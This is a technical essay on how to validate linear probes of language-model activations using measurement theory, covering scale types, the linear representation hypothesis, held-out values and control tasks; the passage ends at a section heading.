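# What a linear probe must show before we say a model represents a quantity

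## Linear probes and scales of measurement

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers a neural network computes internally, fitted to predict a label for each input. The label might be the size of a number in the text, the date of an event, or whether a statement is true. To fit a probe, a researcher runs the network on a set of labelled inputs, records the internal numbers, and adjusts the probe's weights to predict the labels, leaving the network unchanged. When the probe predicts the label well on new inputs, researchers often say that the model represents the labelled quantity.

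Linear probing comes from neuroscience, where researchers in the early 2000s trained statistical models to infer what a person was seeing from patterns of brain activity. Several groups applied the method to artificial networks around 2016. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) calls it "a standard tool" and traces it to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio.

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists and philosophers of science argued over whether the numbers assigned to loudness or intelligence measured anything. The tests for probes depend on the theory that came out of this debate, which distinguishes between the different claims we might be making when we say that something "represents" a quantity.

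### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for the vector at every token position, using the vectors at other positions as well, and adds the update to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

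A sentence of twelve tokens therefore yields 312 activations in a model with 26 layers, such as Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, and a researcher has to choose among them. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, recorded activations at the tokens they had labelled, such as a bracket with its nesting depth. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) describes probes on the last token of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8b, where each activation has 4,096 coordinates. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of the numbers that models give when asked about themselves, averages over all the tokens of a response. Researchers commonly fit one probe per layer and report the best score, but *Don't Ask* acknowledges that this score is inflated when the same texts are used both to choose the layer and to compute the score.

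### Fitting the probe

The probe is a single equation:

y = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of the coordinates of h, each multiplied by its weight. With h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, 0) and b = 4, the output y is 1 − 1 + 0 + 4 = 4. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, and y measures how far along that direction an activation lies. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts as such directions.

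For a numerical label, researchers usually find w and b by ridge regression. Write t for the label. Ridge regression chooses the w and b that make

Σ(t − y)² + λ‖w‖²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the training inputs and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. The second term matters because activations have so many coordinates. The Llama probes had 4,096 weights to fit on 9,500 data points, and with that much freedom a probe can match accidents of its training data. A fair score has to come from data outside the fit, and *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* uses 250,000 further points for it.

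For a yes-or-no label, the usual method is logistic regression. It passes y through an S-shaped function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. It chooses w and b to maximise the sum of the log probabilities that the probe gives to the correct labels, which pushes p up for positive training cases and down for negative ones. With more than two classes, each class gets its own weights and constant.

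Some researchers find a probe's weights without regression. *Don't Ask* averages the activations under each of two contrasting instructions, subtracts one average from the other, and divides each coordinate by its variance so that a few highly variable coordinates do not dominate. The result is a weight vector, so the readout is still a weighted sum.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, give two reasons for restricting a probe to a weighted sum, even though a more flexible function would predict better. A sufficiently flexible probe can memorise even random labels. It can also perform the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network. Neuroscientists call this second problem "decoding from the retina", because the retina contains all the information needed to recognise a face but does not recognise faces. A linear probe is less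 able to do either. Many neuroscientists also treat what a linear probe can decode as a proxy for what a later stage of processing could easily extract. Ivanova and colleagues accept this only as a rough proxy, since most of the transformations between a language model's layers are nonlinear.

### Three ways to score a probe

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average label, t̄:

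R² = 1 − Σ(t − y)² / Σ(t − t̄)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the constant guess. On new data R² can fall below 0, which means the constant guess would have done better. Bassi and Tomar fitted ridge probes to the magnitude of numbers in web text. On the training data R² exceeded 0.93 in all three of their models. On test data the best layers reached 0.54 to 0.69, and R² was negative at the deeper layers of one model.

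Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the numbers. The usual form, Spearman's, replaces each label and each output with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It equals 1 when the probe puts the inputs in the right order and −1 when it reverses that order.

AUROC applies to yes-or-no labels and is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.5 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A probe that guesses at random would get about 0.5.

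Of the three scores, only R² can change when the outputs pass through an increasing function, which may stretch or squeeze the numbers but keeps their order. Suppose a probe outputs exactly 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four inputs with those labels. R² and rank correlation both equal 1. Cubing the outputs gives 1, 8, 27 and 64. Rank correlation is still 1 because the order has not changed, but R² drops to about −841. AUROC also depends only on order, so cubing the scores in the previous paragraph leaves it at 0.75, and it is the same whether computed from a logistic probe's y or its p.

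A high R² does not guarantee even spacing. Refitting a straight line to the four cubes brings R² back up to 0.91, although the gaps between them are 7, 19 and 37. Some studies report both R² and a rank correlation. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026), for instance, plots the two layer by layer for digits, months and adjectives of size.

R² also depends on how researchers label the quantity, a choice that is independent of the model. Bassi and Tomar labelled each number in their texts with its order of magnitude, the whole-number part of its base-10 logarithm, so 5,000 and 9,000 both received a 3 and 10,000 received a 4. The logarithm itself or the raw value would have put the numbers in an order consistent with theirs, but the labels would have been spaced very differently, giving the probe a very different target. Whether one such labelling is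 more correct than another is a question for the theory of measurement.

### The representational theory of measurement

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the most influential mathematical account of measurement is the representational theory, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes and his collaborators developed from the 1950s onwards. The theory starts with an empirical structure, which is a set of objects and the observable relations among them. Measuring the objects means mapping them to numbers so that relations among the numbers mirror the observed relations. Mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism.

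Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, illustrates the idea with rigid rods. Lay two rods side by side with their left ends together, and see which one sticks out on the right. This gives an ordering, and we can assign numbers so that the longer rod always gets the larger number. Rods also allow a second operation. Put two of them end to end in a straight line, and find a third rod that matches the pair. We can choose the numbers so that the third rod's number is the sum of the other two. In symbols, with f for the mapping, ≽ for "at least as long as" and ∘ for laying end to end:

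f(x) ≥ f(y) exactly when x ≽ y, and f(x ∘ y) = f(x) + f(y)

Two questions then arise for any proposed measurement. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call them existence and uniqueness.

The existence question is whether any mapping preserves the observed relations, and sometimes none does. An ordering must be transitive, so if x is at least as long as y, and y is at least as long as z, then x must be at least as long as z. Judgements of equal loudness can violate transitivity. A listener may hear tone a as equal in loudness to tone b, and b as equal to c, but a as clearly louder than c. No assignment that gives equal numbers to equally loud tones can fit these judgements, because a and c would need both the same number and different numbers. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) use this case in *Basic Measurement Theory* to motivate a weaker kind of ordering.

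Uniqueness concerns how many different mappings would work, once we know that one exists. The more structure the observations contain, the fewer mappings fit them. If we can only compare objects side by side, any numbers in the right order will do. If laying objects end to end must also correspond to adding their numbers, we can choose only the unit, such as inches or centimetres.

The spacing of the numbers thus depends on which operation they have to mirror. In Hand's example, two rods are joined at a right angle instead of laid end to end, and the result is the third rod that closes the triangle. The numbers that add up under this operation are the squares of ordinary lengths. Rods of 3 and 4 units joined at a right angle match a rod of 5 units, and 9 + 16 = 25. A ruler marked in squares would order all rods exactly as an ordinary ruler does, but would give a different value for nearly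 every interval between them. Both rulers are valid because each mirrors a different operation on the same rods.

### Scale types and admissible transformations

The relabellings that leave a scale's information intact, now called admissible transformations, define its type. Stevens (1946) introduced the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years failing to agree on whether human sensation could be measured. He distinguished four types, and later researchers added a fifth, the absolute scale.

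| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | What the numbers convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one substitution | county codes on licence plates | same or different |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | Mohs hardness | order |
| Interval | x → ax + c, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius | order and relative size of differences |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | length | all of that, and ratios |
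| Absolute | none, except leaving x as it is | probability, counts | the number itself |

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which of them scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Corundum, at 9, is one step above topaz and one step below diamond, but the size of a step carries no information. Diamond is about four times harder than corundum on an absolute scale, according to The Open University's teaching material. A geologist could renumber diamond as 40 without losing anything the scratch test established.

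On an interval scale, differences become comparable. Suppes and Zinnes take three days with maximum temperatures of 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 0.95 times the second, and this ratio stays the same after conversion to Celsius. Ratios of the temperatures themselves change. The ratio of 110 °F to 100 °F is 1.10, but the same temperatures in Celsius are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation. By this definition, the comparison of temperature rises is meaningful, but the claim that a 110 °F day is "1.10 times as hot" as a 100 °F day is not.

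An interval scale requires some observation that shows when two differences are equal. For temperature, Stevens used equal volumes of expansion in a thermometer. When no such convenient observation is available, theorists can use comparisons of differences or the joint effects of two attributes.

Length has a true zero, so a rod twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Probabilities add as lengths do, though only for events that cannot occur together. Their unit is fixed because certainty has probability 1, so they cannot be converted to another scale and remain probabilities. Squaring a set of probabilities preserves their ranking but changes a fair coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.25, which is wrong. A score can therefore rank cases perfectly and still fail as a probability, so confidence scores also need a calibration check, which compares stated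 probabilities with observed frequencies.

### Averages on an ordinal scale

The type of scale matters even when comparing two averages. Suppose one box holds gypsum, calcite and diamond, with Mohs numbers 2, 3 and 10, and another holds apatite, orthoclase and quartz, with Mohs numbers 5, 6 and 7.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohs numbers | 2, 3, 10 (mean 5) | 5, 6, 7 (mean 6) | Box 2 |
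| Diamond renumbered as 40 | 2, 3, 40 (mean 15) | 5, 6, 7 (mean 6) | Box 1 |

The minerals stay in the same order, but the box with the larger mean changes. "Box 2 is harder on average" is therefore not a meaningful statement about scratch hardness. The medians, 3 and 6, keep their order under any increasing function. On an interval scale, the means can be compared too, because the transformation x → ax + c, with a positive, sends each mean m to am + c, so the larger mean stays larger.

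Hand identifies an exception. No increasing function can reverse the order of two groups' means if, at every threshold, one group has at least as large a share of its members above it as the other. For example, a box with 5, 6 and 7 has a higher mean than a box with 2, 3 and 4 under any renumbering that preserves the order. If a probe's scores on two sets of prompts meet this condition, a higher average on one set is safe to report as a difference in order. Otherwise, the comparison depends on the spacing between scores, which someone has to justify.

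Stevens wanted scale types to determine which statistics researchers may use, and statisticians have resisted ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that the typology takes no account of early criticisms or of decades of progress in data analysis. Even Stevens conceded that taking means of ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results". His rules are also odd in places. He classed rank correlation as a statistic for interval scales because it treats successive ranks as equally spaced, although applying any increasing function to the data leaves its value unchanged.

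Hand's resolution of the dispute seems right for probes. Anyone may compute a mean from any numbers, but there are limits on what we can infer from it about the objects. He also separates two aims that researchers tend to confuse. Representational measurement tries to capture relations that hold among the objects. Operational measurement defines an attribute by the procedure that yields the number, and is justified by its usefulness for prediction. A probe that flags suspicious outputs for human review needs only an operational justification, whereas the claim that a model represents a quantity needs a representational one.

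### What a probe's output leaves open

Suppes and Zinnes describe a spring balance that is in much the same position as a probe. To build it, a maker hangs two known weights from a spring, say 32 kg and 212 kg, marks where the pointer comes to rest each time, and divides the space between the marks into 180 equal parts. The readings form a ratio scale because other procedures have already established a ratio scale for mass and the physics of springs connects the pointer to it, not because the divisions are even. If mass could only be ordered, and the spring merely stretched further for heavier objects, the maker could follow the same steps and produce the same dial, but the readings would be ordinal. We therefore can't tell from the dial or the calibration procedure whether the readings form a ratio scale or only an ordinal one.

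A researcher fits a probe the way a spring maker calibrates a spring, by adjusting it until its outputs match known values. Ridge regression returns real numbers even when the labels only rank or name things. A probe fitted to Mohs hardness might give 6.3 for one mineral's description and 7.3 for another's, but the difference would be 1.0 only because of how Friedrich Mohs numbered his scale. A probe fitted to the county codes on licence plates would still return values such as 12.4, which is no county's code.

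## Stating the claim before testing it

A linear probe outputs numbers whatever labels it is trained on, so researchers who claim that a model represents a quantity must specify what the claim rules out before they test it. They often rely instead on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its usual form rules out very little.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" dates from 1976, when psychologists used it to describe the idea that people place numerical samples along an imaginary number line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found five papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 447 new ones in 2025.

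The strong version of the hypothesis holds that networks encode every feature they use as a direction. Counterexamples have refuted it, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version holds that networks encode some features as directions. No experiment can refute it, because if a test fails for one feature, a defender can reply that the weak version never claimed to cover that feature.

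Lee and colleagues therefore propose to state the hypothesis for one feature at a time, and to fix four details in advance: the model, the location inside it (layer and token position), the definition of the feature, and the dataset. Write h(x) for the activation that input x produces at the chosen location, and y(x) for the correct label. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and constant b satisfy

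average loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where the average runs over the dataset, the loss measures the size of an error, and ε is the largest average error the researcher will accept. The claim fails if no weighted sum gets the error down to ε.

The definition of the feature can decide the result. OthelloGPT is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the discs as black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, but probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. The dataset matters too. GloVe assigns each word a fixed vector based on which words occur near it in text. Adding and subtracting these vectors solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" in one test, but under 30% in a larger one.

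### Three senses of linear representation

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses of "linear representation". In the subspace sense, the vectors for pairs of words that differ only in the concept all differ in the same direction, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the probability of a concept's value, such as the probability that the next word will be French. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept's value without changing unrelated concepts.

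Park and colleagues proved that these senses are connected at a model's last layer. There the model has one vector, λ, for the text so far and another, γ(y), for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). If we know that the next word is either "king" or "queen", then

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference on the right is the direction from the subspace sense, and here it serves as a probe's weights. If every male-female pair differs in the same direction, the same weights work for all of them, up to a positive factor. Another theorem shows that adding a suitable vector to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender.

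The proofs cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a network. The proofs also cover only concepts with two values. Such concepts have only one gap between values, so the proofs don't establish whether the gaps are equal for a quantity with many values, such as a date.

### The world, the activations and the answers

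The claim that a model represents people's years of birth involves three structures. The first is the actual order of people's births and the number of years between them. The second is the geometric arrangement of the activations that their names produce inside the model. The third is the model's outputs about what year people were born and which of two people was born earlier.

Researchers can take a probe's labels from the world or from the model's outputs. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used the years the model gave when asked. If a model wrongly gives 1912 as someone's birth year, a probe fitted to the model's answers has a different target from one fitted to the historical record. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model that gets the order of two births wrong also represents the two people in the wrong order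 along its birth-year direction.

A linear probe can recover a quantity even when the activations that represent it don't lie along a straight line. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that models represent successive years along a curved, rippled path. They trace this shape to the training text, where how strongly two years tend to appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are. From this they derived that each main coordinate of a year's vector rises and falls as a wave from one year to the next. A linear probe can still recover the year because a weighted sum of these waves can approximate a value that increases steadily with the year.

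We therefore have to say which relation the numbers are supposed to represent. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes that every measurement claim about AI should declare four things: the objects and the relations among them, the number system, the mapping between the two, and the admissible transformations. Its examples are mostly about whole systems, such as leaderboards, which give an ordinal scale, and energy consumption, which gives a ratio scale. In a probing study, the labels supply the number system and the fitted weights supply the mapping. But these studies usually don't state the relations among the activations, so we cannot work out which transformations are admissible.

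One candidate for "more than" is position along a direction. Heinzerling and Inui define a monotonic representation as one where activations differ by multiples of a single vector u, with larger multiples for larger quantities. Taken literally, this would put all the activations on one line, so in practice researchers look only at how far each lies along u. The other candidate is the model's answer when asked which of two people was born later. This is closer to comparing the lengths of two rods by laying them side by side, but the answers, like judgements of loudness, might not be transitive.

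"An equal difference" is harder to define because distance between activations, the obvious measure, need not be additive: the distances across two successive gaps may not sum to the distance across both. In their theory, Karkada and colleagues model the dot product of the vectors for two years as e^(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the gap between the years and σ is a constant. The squared distance between the vectors is then 2 − 2e^(−Δ/σ). If σ is 50 years, a gap of 50 years gives a distance of 1.12 and a gap of 100 years gives 1.32. Equal gaps always give equal distances, but doubling the gap here increases the distance by only 17%.

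Distances also depend on a coordinate system that training does not fix. Park and colleagues show that we can apply any invertible linear map to the last layer's activations without changing any output probability, if we also change the word vectors to compensate. For example, the steps from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (1, 0) to (1, 1) both have length 1, but stretching the second coordinate tenfold makes the second step ten times as long as the first. Two steps that are equal as vectors, however, remain equal under any such map. We can also preserve a linear probe's readings by changing its weights to undo the map. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that researchers choose a family of probes by which transformations leave the family unchanged. Linear probes are the simplest family that results.

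The best candidate for "an equal difference" is therefore an equal step along one direction. To give the steps a meaning independent of the probe, we can add them to an activation and check whether each changes the model's answer by the same amount.

### Four claims and what would refute them

"The model represents X" can now be split into four claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
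|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts X on new inputs better than suitable controls do | The controls predict X equally well |
| Ordered | The probe's readings rise with X, even for values absent from its training data | Held-out values come out in the wrong order |
| Evenly spaced | Equal differences in X match equal differences in the model, under a relation chosen in advance | The matching differences shrink, grow or jump as X increases |
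| Used | Changing the encoding of X changes the model's outputs as a change in X should | The outputs stay the same, or change in ways unrelated to X |

Even spacing requires order, and order requires that X be decodable. None of these properties shows that the model uses X, because an activation could hold perfectly spaced dates that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction between whether a representation forms, which probes can test, and whether the model uses it, which requires an intervention to test.

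A model can also use a quantity that is unevenly spaced along a direction. Heinzerling and Inui prompted Llama-2-13B for Karl Popper's birth year while adding larger and larger multiples of a birth-year direction to its activations. With nothing added, the output was 1902, the correct year. Over eight equal steps, the outputs were 1902, 1929, 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968, 1968 and 2012. The years never decrease, so this direction affects the output in the right order, but steps of the same size add anywhere from 0 to 44 years.

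### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether language models contain something like a map and a timeline. They ran the names of places, people and works, along with news headlines, through the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. At every layer they recorded the activation at the last token of the name and fitted ridge probes to latitude and longitude, or to a date. They also fitted nonlinear probes, small neural networks with 256 hidden units. The table gives R² on test data for the largest model, 60% of the way through its layers.

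| Dataset | Entries | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

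These scores support the claim that places and dates are decodable, though only weakly for New York, where many of the places are obscure. As a control, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaced the activations with averages of fixed word vectors such as GloVe's. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the world's places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Probes on the smallest Llama-2 model do clearly better, at 0.87 and 0.78, but the word vectors give more than half of each score without a language model.

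The nonlinear probes improve R² by at most 0.015, so they recover little that a weighted sum misses. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that they are linearly decodable. Only the weaker conclusion follows, because the years that Karkada and colleagues studied are also linearly decodable, yet they lie on a curve.

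The evidence for order is mixed. Gurnee and Tegmark note that a model might encode only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates from the labels and produce a good map that the model does not contain. According to Barenholtz, predicting each place's position as the average for places in its country gives an R² of 0.96. Within countries, readings from the smallest Llama-2 model correlate only weakly with true position (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), and within centuries they barely correlate with year of death (0.12).

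Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries or centuries out of the probe's training data to check whether it had simply memorised the groups. They scored each prediction by the share of other entries whose predictions fell closer to the true location or date, so random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better. In the largest model, leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Leaving out a country raised it from 0.071 to 0.164, and the probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Barenholtz left out larger blocks. The smallest model's R² was negative for both coordinates when a whole continent was missing, and 0.19 when a fifth of the historical figures, all from one period, were missing. These results support a rough ordering of dates from century to century, but not a fine ordering within centuries, and the case for places is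 weaker.

No result here tests for even spacing, and one suggests that some of it comes from the probe. When Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to a few main components, the rank correlation was already high but R² was still much lower. They infer that a probe needs its extra parameters to convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

To test whether the model uses information about dates, Gurnee and Tegmark turned to single neurons. One neuron in the smallest model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and ended "was written in 19", and setting this neuron to different values changed the decade that the model predicted. This is evidence that the neuron affects stated dates, but it does not show that the model uses the whole direction the probe found. The neuron also affects other predictions.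 When they set it to zero and ran the model on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most involved the digits of a year, and most of the others were in the titles of songs and albums.

### Mach's thermometers

The conversion into degrees and years raises an older problem of how to justify the spacing of a scale. Suppose we fill two thermometers with different fluids, mark both at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divide the space between the marks into 100 equal parts. The two will agree at 0 and 100, but in between, one might read 50 when the other reads 47, because the rate of expansion changes with temperature differently in each fluid. To find out which fluid expands uniformly, we would need to know when the temperature had risen by equal amounts, which already requires a thermometer with the right spacing.

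The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that "equal temperature intervals" has no definite meaning until scientists choose a standard fluid by convention. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes the general difficulty as circular, because we need a reliable instrument to test a theory of a quantity, but we need a theory of the quantity to tell whether the instrument is reliable.

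A researcher must choose whether to label numbers with their raw values or their logarithms. A conventionalist would say this is like choosing the fluid for a thermometer, and that there is no further question about which spacing the model itself uses.

Realists hold that quantities have a structure whether or not anyone measures them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of their main arguments. First, if the choice of method determined the true values, it would be hard to explain what scientists mean by error or why they try to reduce it. Second, different methods often give similar results, which makes sense if they all respond to the same facts.

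Drawing on the philosopher Hasok Chang, Tal reports that scientists settled on air as the standard for thermometers in the mid-nineteenth century, after careful experiments on how reproducible different thermometers' readings were. They improved the concept of temperature and the instruments together, using each to correct the other. This history suggests that the standard was neither a free choice nor a simple discovery.

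For probes, I would put the line between convention and fact as follows.

Calendar years are evenly spaced, but a model may not represent them that way. Using them as labels is a convention that determines which question we test, and the answer can still be no. Suppose that equal steps along a direction changed the year the model outputs by equal amounts, and that the model's answers fitted the same spacing when it was prompted to pick the longer of two gaps between dates. Those answers don't depend on the researcher's labels, so the choice of labels could not explain the agreement. If the two procedures disagreed, or if only the probe's readings were evenly spaced, the even spacing would come from the labels.

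## Testing for order: held-out values, controls and confounds

A probe's good score on new text doesn't show that the model represents a quantity's values in order. The probe may have learned each value as a separate label, or it may be relying on another feature of the text that rises with the quantity.

### Splitting the data by value

Researchers usually split their data by input, for example by training a probe on 80% of the labelled tokens and testing it on the other 20%. If the labels are bracket-nesting depths from 0 to 10, the test set contains new brackets but no new depths. The probe can therefore score well just by recognising each depth and returning the matching number.

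A linear probe can fit arbitrary labels. Each depth has a centroid, the average activation over all tokens at that depth. With eleven depths and at least ten dimensions, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant can almost always assign the centroids any eleven numbers we choose. The same centroids could therefore give the depths in order, in reverse or scrambled. If the probe's readings are in order for the depths used in training, that order may have come from the labels.

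Splitting by input can also leak information more directly. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) reports R² values of 0.91 and 0.88 for probes on two versions of a small model, but describes them as optimistic because windows from the same sequence could fall on both sides of the split.

The remedy is to test the probe on values left out of training entirely. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes on 80% of the integers in a range and tested them on the other 20%. For integers from 0 to 999, a linear probe on GloVe's word vectors had a typical error of 23 on the held-out numbers, against 275 for a probe on random vectors. Random vectors contain no pattern that carries over to new numbers, so the lower error means that GloVe's vectors do.

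Most of those held-out numbers lay between numbers in the training data, so this tested interpolation. Extrapolation, to values outside the training range, is harder. Wallace and colleagues trained probes on integers between −500 and 500 and tested them on integers as low as −2,000 and as high as 2,000, and the probes failed. With word2vec, another set of fixed word vectors, the predictions fell almost steadily as the true number rose, while with BERT, an early language model, they mostly stayed near the highest number in training.

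Activations can be ordered even when a linear probe fails to extrapolate. Suppose a model places the values of a quantity around a circle, and we fit a linear probe to the points from 0° to 90°. The probe's readings will rise until 135° and then fall, even though the points stay in order around the circle. Interpolation tests whether neighbouring values lie in order, while extrapolation also requires one straight direction to carry that order across the whole range.

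Some quantities have few values. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) notes that holding out one day of the week leaves only six to fit a probe on. A common solution is to leave out one value, predict it from the rest, and repeat for each value. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* did this for the digits 0 to 9 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. R² fell below zero in the middle layers, which the paper attributes to the token "0" lying far from the other digits.

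However, zero is the wrong benchmark for this procedure, because a probe that has learned nothing and always guesses the average of its training labels scores below zero. That average is 4 when we leave out 9 and 5 when we leave out 0, so the guesses are in exactly the reverse order of the true digits. Their rank correlation with the true digits is −1, and R² is 1 − (10/9)², or about −0.23.

Holding out two values at a time avoids this bias. The same probe reads both held-out values, and we check only whether the larger one gets the higher reading. The seven days of the week form 21 such pairs, and a probe that has learned nothing should get about half of them right.

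### Control tasks and untrained networks

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the inputs and refit the probe. Its test score should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has a flaw, such as choosing the best layer on the test data. But this control cannot detect whether the original probe memorised a label for each value, because shuffling breaks the link between values and labels that memorising depends on.

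In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on a real task and a control task with arbitrary labels. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They called the difference between real and control accuracy the probe's selectivity.

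The table gives their results for ELMo, an early language model, and for a network that used ELMo's word vectors but had random, untrained weights in the layers that combine words.

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
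| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural network probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the control, so its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a great deal. Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but their higher selectivity suggests that they depend less on recognising individual words.

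*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control it has only one tag, and for words absent from training a probe can do no better than guess the most frequent tag. This is a good reason not to treat a selectivity of 26 as a measure of how much grammar ELMo encodes. Selectivity can still show that one probe memorises more than another.

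For an ordered quantity, the equivalent control is to relabel the values arbitrarily, for example by giving every bracket at depth 3 the label 7 and every bracket at depth 4 the label 2. If the researcher splits the data by input, a probe may predict these labels nearly as well as the real ones. On held-out values, a probe trained on the arbitrary labels has no basis for its predictions. If a probe trained on the real labels puts held-out values in the right order, it must therefore be using some structure in the activations.

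A probe on an untrained network shows how much can be decoded from the input and the architecture alone. Wallace and colleagues tested an untrained network that reads numbers character by character. Given five numbers between 0 and 99, a probe on its outputs picked the largest 97% of the time, compared with 95% for a probe on BERT. A number's digits determine its size, so if a network passes the digits along in a usable form, a probe can be accurate even if the network has learned nothing about numbers.

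### Surface features that rise with the quantity

A probe can pass all of these controls and still read the wrong quantity. Better writers tend to write longer essays, so a probe for writing ability might read essay length. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a probe for numerical size might read frequency. Holding out values doesn't rule out these confounds, because length and frequency also change smoothly from one value to the next.

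One check is to predict the label from surface features alone, using the same train-test split. If length, token identity and frequency predict it as well as the activations do, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond those features. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) instead built digit count into the control, training probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the real one.

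A more general method is to shuffle labels only among inputs that share the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied it to activations from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching, or copying an activation into another run of the model, succeeds. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The control shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other pattern. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

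The same method would work for brackets if we shuffled depths among identical tokens, and for essays if we shuffled grades among essays of similar length. A deception probe needs a similar control if its deceptive and honest examples come from different kinds of prompt.

### Rank correlation and pairs of values

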